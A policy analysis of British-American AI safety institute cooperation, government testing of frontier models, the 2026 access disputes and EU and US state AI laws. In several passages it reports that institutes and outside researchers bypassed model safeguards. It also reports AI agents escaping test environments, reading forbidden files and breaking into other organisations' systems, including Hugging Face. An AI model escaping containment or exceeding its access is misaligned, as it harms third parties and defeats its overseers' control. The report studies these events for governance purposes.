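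This exercise was joint in the strict sense, and it appears to satisfy the 2024 promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model, although a third country took part. It involved no unreleased model and no dangerous capability. Starting with easy material was sensible, because two teams that get different scores on a familiar mathematics test can look for the cause without worrying about classified information. AISI's scores changed by ten points between November and December, which shows that institutes need to know exactly how each ran its tests before they rely on each other's scores, and why the practice was worthwhile.

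AISI also writes guidance for people outside any agreement. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Developers in any country can follow public guidance, but any resulting improvement is due to AISI's research and would have happened without a bilateral agreement.

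The published work divides as follows. "None reported" means that neither the institutes nor the developer has described a change, though the developer may have made one.

| Work | Testers | Form of cooperation | Change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1, 2024** | AISI, CAISI and Singapore's institute | Joint | None reported |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024** | AISI and CAISI | Parallel tests, joint report | None reported |
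| **o1, 2024** | AISI and CAISI | Parallel tests, joint report | None reported |
| **ChatGPT Agent's security, 2025** | CAISI | One institute | Two flaws fixed within a business day |
| **OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025** | AISI | One institute | Several kinds of fix after more than a dozen reports |
| **Anthropic's classifiers, 2025** | AISI and CAISI | At least parallel | Patches and one redesign |
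| **Mythos Preview, 2026** | AISI | One institute | None reported |
| **Fable 5 before release, 2026** | US government, AISI, private testers | Unclear | None reported |

The confirmed fixes come mostly from work by one institute, or from work where the developer did not say which of the two institutes contributed what. They are the best evidence for government testing, but weaker evidence for cooperation between governments. Parallel testing can still be useful because a second institute can check the first one's conclusions.

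### Would someone else have found the flaws?

OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, in three campaigns, in addition to AISI's work. It also reports working with other outside partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a private non-profit, as an outside tester alongside AISI and CAISI. Anthropic also pays members of the public who report weaknesses. Any of these testers might have found some of the flaws that the institutes reported.

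A developer could estimate the overlap by recording the flaws it knows about before the institute reports. Let D be the number the developer finds, I the number the institute finds, and B the number that both find. The institute's own contribution and the estimated total number of flaws are then:

Contribution = I − B

Total = (D × I) / B

Suppose the developer finds 30 flaws and the institute finds 12, of which the developer already knew nine. The institute has added only three, although it could truthfully report finding 12. The developer found three quarters of the institute's flaws, so it probably found about three quarters of all the flaws. The estimated total is therefore 40, which leaves about seven that neither has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals they catch twice. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find,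 but both teams are likely to find the easy ones, so the true number of remaining flaws is probably higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing that would allow this calculation. The closest evidence is that OpenAI called the two flaws CAISI found "novel", which implies that the company did not know about them. They are therefore the strongest published case of an institute improving a product. OpenAI or a private researcher might still have found them later, in which case CAISI only got them fixed sooner. Even a few months could matter a great deal when a flaw lets an attacker impersonate users.

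In the case of Fable 5, by contrast, researchers at Amazon reported a way past one of the model's safeguards after all the pre-release testing, and their report led to the US export directive of June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The institutes might have noticed similar behaviour and considered it harmless, or they might have missed it. While under a legal order that no testing agreement could have imposed, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

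eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model escape the limits of its test environment and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner cannot have been AISI, since no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. It could have been CAISI or a private company. Other testers can evidently find problems when AISI is absent, but one model is not enough to show what AISI would have added.

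Governments are hardest to replace when a test requires secret knowledge, so AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is more likely to have made a difference than its reports on more ordinary weaknesses. Developers also could not easily have hired the specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency who, in CAISI's o1 test, read the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

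### From a fixed flaw to a successful agreement

The institutes get access through their own arrangements with developers, so the bilateral agreement may not have helped them find flaws, even those that only an institute could have found. CAISI could have reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent even if Britain had never set up an institute, and AISI could have tested OpenAI's biological safeguards without a memorandum between Britain and the United States.

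The agreement would deserve some credit if one institute had used the other's method to find a flaw, or if a developer had given one institute access because the other vouched for it. The institutes may have such cases, but they have not published any. When CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST announced that it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration" with the British institute. A developer may take a concern more seriously when it hears it from two governments, and it may save time if the governments have already settled their differences, but the accounts of 2025 do not show whether this happened.

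AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the results of 2025 to detailed access to the companies' systems, which it says benefited its evaluations, and to successful collaboration with CAISI, which it says underscores the value of the partnership between the two countries. The companies' accounts support the first claim with a long list of what they provided, from unprotected versions of models to internal documents, but there is much less evidence for the value of the partnership.

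No published result shows that a joint test delayed or cancelled a release. Anthropic released Sonnet after both institutes had bypassed its safeguards, and OpenAI released o1 thirteen days before the institutes published their report. OpenAI did not tie AISI's work in 2025 to any particular launch, and wrote that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single test before release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but has not attributed that decision to AISI. Some delays may have gone unreported, since a company would have little reason to announce that it had postponed a launch for a week to repair a flaw. A cancelled release would be harder to hide if customers were expecting the model.

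### Results that stay private

Companies decide most of what the public learns about these tests. The institutes' accounts of their work in 2025 are short and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, says that the two institutes tested a version of it but omits their results. The institutes published the results separately in that case. Otherwise, readers would have known only that governments had tested the model.

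The companies' accounts concentrate on flaws that they fixed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a serious weakness that it decided to leave alone, a repair that failed or a disagreement with an institute about how dangerous something was. There may have been none, but the accounts would look the same if developers had ignored half of the reports they received, and outsiders cannot check. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula faced this limit when they reviewed one of Anthropic's safety reports. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the report is, but does not evaluate the models.

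Some secrecy about flaws is necessary, but counts are less sensitive than descriptions. A developer could publish how many flaws an institute reported in a year, how many of those the developer already knew about and how many it fixed before release, without explaining how any of them worked. The public would learn more about the effect of government testing from those three figures than from CAISI's count of 40 evaluations. If the institutes also recorded which discoveries depended on a method or warning from their partner, governments could see how much the agreements add to what each institute achieves alone.

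## The 2026 disputes over British access to American models

AISI could attack OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 because both companies gave it access and the US government did not prevent it. In 2026 the US government began to restrict who could use the newest American models. In June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using two of them. In September, according to unnamed officials, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. These months are therefore a better test of the British-American agreements than the two calmer years before.

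Some of the events are on the public record, while newspapers reported others from sources who would not give their names:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **12 June** | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Wording of the order, Anthropic's statement |
| **By 27 June** | The US lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 | Press reports |
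| **1 September** | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement, AISI's letter to Parliament |
| **24 September** | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI | Unnamed American sources, then an unnamed British official |
| **11 October** | The Telegraph reports that the US has dropped the request | Press report without public American confirmation |
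| **12 October** | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announces that AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Public speech |
| **1 December** | AISI publishes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's technical report |

### The June order

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic the order three days after it released the two models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the instruction to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target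 specific AI models.

The quoted words make no exception for allied governments or their testers. AISI had finished at least some of its work by then. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She added that the government was in touch with Washington and "monitoring the situation closely", which makes it sound as though Britain was watching from outside and had not been consulted beforehand.

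American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them. The controls ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Washington therefore gained earlier access to new models, while AISI's access still depended on Anthropic's consent and on Washington not objecting.

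### Mythos 5.1 and AISI's letter

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners as quickly as possible. The Financial Times reported on 9 September that AISI had not been able to test the model before its release. IT Pro describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

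Anthropic gave no reason. Some officials in London suspected that it had acted at Washington's request but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story. The summary also mentions an August report, published before Mythos 5.1 came out, that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

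AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave its account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had waited almost two months for AISI to respond to its request for a meeting. On Mythos 5.1, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* also quotes his assurance that AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and other companies and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. In the quoted passages, de Zoete confirms the loss of one model but does not explain it.

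De Zoete also wrote in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Cabinet Office had told IT Pro the same thing on 9 September and dated the test to the previous week. The government is usually less forthcoming. When an MP asked in January which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Official silence about a model is therefore poor evidence that AISI lacks access to it, and the government is more likely to name a model when the answer reflects well on AISI, as this test did.

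So at the beginning of September, AISI could test one American developer's leading model but not another's, which is hard to reconcile with a general American ban at that date. Anthropic also gave a foreign public body an older model, though not its new one. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 on 10 September, when the model was three months old.

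### The request and the 17 days

According to CNA, Politico based its report of 24 September on two people, one familiar with the matter and the other a senior Trump administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. The White House and the two companies did not confirm it. The request was probably real, since sources in both governments described it, but neither government has published its wording or the date the companies received it.

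Seventeen days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. This figure is often given as the length of AISI's exclusion, but the request must have begun before the first report and may have ended before the second. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. But if neither company had a new model ready for AISI between the two reports, the request may have had no effect on the institute in that time.

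The administration official told Politico that a US review was "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra could be consistent with that policy if American agencies had looked at the model first. The official may also have presented a recent decision as an established practice.

### Why Washington wanted to go first

The White House argued that it had to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at hacking can find weaknesses in a government's networks, and the government would rather fix them before anyone else has the model. The request also followed several incidents in which AI agents had got into real computer systems without permission, including an Australian government health portal.

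Britain follows much the same reasoning at home. Narayan announced in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. If repairs can happen that fast, a head start of a few weeks is very valuable to a government. Security is also a reason to limit the number of places that hold an unreleased model, because each one is another target for thieves.

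A presidential order of 2 June had already formalised the policy by asking developers to give the US government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. The threshold for which models count is classified, so a foreign institute cannot know in advance which ones Washington will want to see first. RUSI mentions a period of thirty days and asks whether that is the minimum a review needs or merely what the two sides could agree on.

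The order of review can matter as much to AISI as access itself. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before its planned release and the American review takes 30 days, AISI has 10 days left. If the model is ready only 30 days before release, AISI has none unless the developer postpones the launch. The security argument justifies letting American agencies start first, but it is a weaker reason to make AISI wait until they finish, because AISI's staff could work beside them in a secure American facility. Neither the published terms of the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 technology deal provides for this.

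### How AISI got access again

The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The next day, at Imperial College London, Narayan described weeks of work with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* used stronger wording, and the latter reported that testing had resumed after the US had blocked access for any testing body abroad. This wording goes beyond the evidence. As The Indian Express points out, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, and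 Narayan's use of "retain" suggests that he does not intend to confirm it.

The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His speech therefore does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic had started sharing again. There is better evidence that OpenAI had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, with its safeguards disabled. AISI could hardly have obtained that version without OpenAI's help, though it may have run the test after the model's release. Neither the speech nor the December test shows whether AISI received Anthropic's newest models.

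### Did the agreements make a difference?

On a pessimistic reading, the agreements gave Britain no protection. The June order came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department. The September request came from a White House office that is not AISI's testing partner. An agreement between two institutes gives neither a say over such decisions. The United States did not break its word either, because the published terms of the 2024 memorandum do not promise access to unreleased models.

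AISI still tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release in the same months, which the pessimist has to explain. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has publicly confirmed it did not test before release. The American institute also remained a partner. On the day of Narayan's speech, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed CAISI, under its newest name, among the bodies whose work with AISI had informed its advice.

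Narayan said that close relations between the two countries had restored access. He partly credited a meeting of ministers and AI company executives that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. A Bloomberg report, which NDTV Profit carried, called the resulting access "preferential". If that is right, Britain got terms that other countries did not.

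Lobbying may well have helped, but at least two other explanations fit the timing. Anthropic had said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it wanted to add international partners quickly, so access might have widened anyway once the American agencies had finished. American policy was also changing. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents. The minister had reason to credit his own diplomacy for the recovered access, and the Americans have not given their version in public.

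Even if diplomacy did work, the channels Narayan described were a royal house party, the UN General Assembly and conversations between ministers, not the testing agreement. Years of good work by the two institutes may have made American officials more willing to listen, and that would be the agreement's most important effect, but none of the people who explained the reversal mentioned it.

The episode is too short and partial to decide between these accounts, since it includes only one documented loss and a request of unknown length. Three dates for each new model would settle much of the argument: when American agencies received it, when they finished with it and when AISI got it. It would also help to know whether institutes without an agreement with Washington received the same models at the same time as AISI. If they did, the British-American agreements contributed little to the recovery.

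The causes of the decisions are uncertain, but the US government made them. It restricted access in June without a procedure for Britain to object, and reportedly reversed the restriction in October without publishing any promise that the reversal would last.

### Parliament's warnings about dependence

Members of Parliament drew this lesson before the September dispute. On 7 July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report on Britain's scientific relations with other countries. *Science diplomacy* (2026) used the June order to illustrate how exposed Britain was. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee criticised the government's idea that Britain can be sovereign through "leverage", meaning control of some technologies that others need without owning everything from chips to models. Its chair,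 Chi Onwurah, warned that without a realistic plan the country could find its access cut off "at the whim of its partners".

She returned to the subject on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. She asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan (2026) did not rule out legislation, writing to Byrne later that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

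### What a legal right of access would change

In November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's protection (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to demand independent checks of developers' safety claims and to delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence.

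Keeping AISI separate from the new regulator makes sense. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The law would still have to specify which of AISI's findings the new regulator could use.

A British right of access would have helped more in September than in June. The White House's September request was informal, and a company with a legal duty to let AISI test its model could have replied that it had no choice. The June order was binding American law, so a company subject to both that order and a British duty would have had to break one of them or keep its model out of Britain. Mythos 5.1 was on sale only in the United States, so a British law that applied to products on the British market would not have covered it.

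Legal powers could allow Britain to delay or prevent a model's UK launch, which access alone does not. In the Lords debate in June, a peer argued for giving AISI such powers, claiming that it had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch and that Anthropic had released them regardless. The minister confirmed the testing but did not respond to the claim. At present Britain has only the companies' assurances. On 13 October representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told Byrne's committee that they would stop or withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report of the hearing. OpenAI's representative added that the company does not always control models that other firms host. AISI would also need access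 to a model to collect the evidence.

The government has been slower than the committee. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI wrote the same day that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

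### What British-built models would change

In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, argued that Britain should train its own model. He thought the institute could lead the work "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced a more ambitious plan for what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. The government has put £500 million into a fund for British AI firms and £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware, in the hope of making components that other countries cannot do without.

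A British model would protect hospitals or ministries that used it from losing service overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. It would help AISI much less, because AISI needs to examine the American models that British companies use and that attackers may use too. A model that cost millions would probably lag well behind the frontier, so testing it would reveal little about the most dangerous new abilities. A frontier model would give Britain something to offer the Americans in exchange for access to theirs, but it would cost far more than Lord Tarassenko estimated.

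Hardware might give Britain leverage if American developers came to rely on a British component. Britain would then have to be willing to withhold it from its closest ally over a testing dispute, which is hard to imagine. AISI's testing skill seems easier to use as leverage, because developers that shut AISI out lose some of the best testers available even if Britain makes no threat.

RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The American government cannot take away a model that a country has already downloaded. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

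### Britain's proposal for common principles

At the UN General Assembly in September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would help countries agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Trump quickly dismissed global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Two days after Burnham and Trump met in New York, Politico published its story about the White House request, which showed how much Britain depended on the United States, one of the countries it was offering to bring to agreement.

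Burnham did not give up. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, names the agreement he wants from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 the "Manchester Compact". It would have four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
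- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Washington is closer to some of these proposals than Trump's language suggests. His task force already wants developers to report security incidents. The proposal on independent experts is harder because it reopens September's question of whether, and when, a foreign institute may examine an American model. If the compact left that to each government, AISI would be no better placed than it was in 2026. Giving recognised institutes a fixed period with each new model would supply what the bilateral agreements lack, but the United States would have to agree, and Trump has so far resisted common rules.

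## How laws in the EU, American states and China affect the same developers

Burnham's compact would require governments to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. EU law already lets the European Commission order a developer to open a model for evaluation and fine one that refuses. American states and China also regulate developers, though for different purposes. Each law's effect on institutes that rely on voluntary access depends on whether it covers the developers they test, can compel access, uses their methods or findings, or conflicts with their work.

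### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as European developers such as Mistral. They all must document their models, tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

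Developers have further duties if their models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. According to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must test how well the model withstands attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. AISI studies several of these, though its remit has excluded bias since 2025.

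The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common way to estimate the number is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. DeepSeek reported an N of 37 billion and a D of 14.8 trillion for V3, its main model at the end of 2024. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. CAISI still considered models built on V3 important enough to test in 2025, so a threshold based on computing power can miss a model that a testing institute finds worrying. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, however, and newer Chinese models may well be above the threshold. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk.

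Most leading Western developers have chosen to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the first list of signatories in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that they do.

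The Code matters to AISI and CAISI because it gives developers a legal reason to invite outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's article on systemic risk requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The Code adds independent external evaluation, with exceptions. A company that rejected the Code might therefore dispute Virkkunen's reading. The EU would still have to decide whether a test by a foreign government's institute counts.

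### What the Commission can demand

Developers' duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that evaluation can take place before release and that the Commission can restrict access to a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine, which for a company with worldwide annual turnover T is:

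Maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

The fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, describes the access that the Commission can order, which can include a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. AISI has to negotiate for each of these. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

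The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but AISI might not qualify. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer during at least the previous twelve months. AISI and private testers such as METR have agreements with the main American developers. The Commission could decide that these agreements do not compromise their independence, but a strict view would rule out many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models.

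It needs such people because only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power to issue orders. To help close the gap, the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. The trade publication etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

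### How far enforcement has gone

Virkkunen told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, by asking developers for information (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Commission sent some requests to developers of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but does not distinguish between the two groups of recipients.

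OpenAI and Anthropic became the main targets because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin had not verified the report. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

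On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but said that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

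Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine under the model rules.

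The dispute will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that it puts testing before release beyond the Commission's reach, and the agents escaped during such testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could still have a case, because the escapes could show that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. These tests reached the real world unintentionally, so each side can argue about whether they count. If the companies win, the Act will be much weaker in the period before release, when AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work.

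The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November asking for the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. An institute's tests could help check these declarations, but developers might then become as wary of the institute as they are of the AI Office.

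### How an EU agency got access to Mythos

The EU obtained a Mythos model through negotiation, later than Britain did. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May 2026 after European lobbying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of access, and that American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not Mythos 5.1. It had less trouble with OpenAI. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

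AISI had no legal powers but had good relations with Anthropic, and it had tested Mythos models months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission couldn't compel access until August and ENISA doesn't hold that power. Anthropic agreed about five weeks after the power took effect. The prospect of a legal order may have encouraged the company to agree, but the Commission's spokesperson credited only "constructive engagement".

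A legal order might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 anyway, because European law gives the Commission the most leverage over models that companies want to sell in Europe, but AISI and CAISI also want to see models that companies are holding back because they are dangerous. A British right of access would have the same weakness.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed AI laws on many subjects. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 200 state and federal laws and regulations, most of which have little to do with frontier models. Colorado's law, for example, concerns discrimination, and California has adopted about 17 laws, mostly on narrow subjects.

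California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers the American companies whose unreleased models AISI and CAISI test. By the estimate above, DeepSeek V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing power needed for the law to apply.

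A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how it uses outside testers, and publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from using models inside the company. The EU's research exemption may leave this internal use uncovered. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company might not qualify unless it also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

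New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Auditors normally check whether a company can prove it did what it said it would do, whereas AISI's staff test the model itself by attacking it. An auditor could still use an institute's report as evidence if the developer shared it.

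California and New York can penalise a company for breaking its safety plan, but neither gives state officials a general right to take a model and test it. CAISI tests models, including unreleased ones, and can find out whether the safeguards in a plan work, but it cannot punish a developer that ignores the results.

SB 53 could also make voluntary cooperation with an institute more reliable. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan. If a developer promises in its plan that AISI or CAISI will test each new model before release, skipping the test could violate California law. The developer could avoid this by wording the promise vaguely or by changing the plan, though it would have to publish its reasons for a significant change. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue of at least $500 million. Still,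 such a promise would have more legal force than any testing commitment in the memoranda between Britain and the United States.

The federal government is the main threat to the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. California's law leaves room for cooperation. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equally strict incident rules, so that a developer which complies with the federal version also satisfies the state. This recognition works in one direction only and depends on the federal government having a strict enough rule.

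### China's rules for AI services

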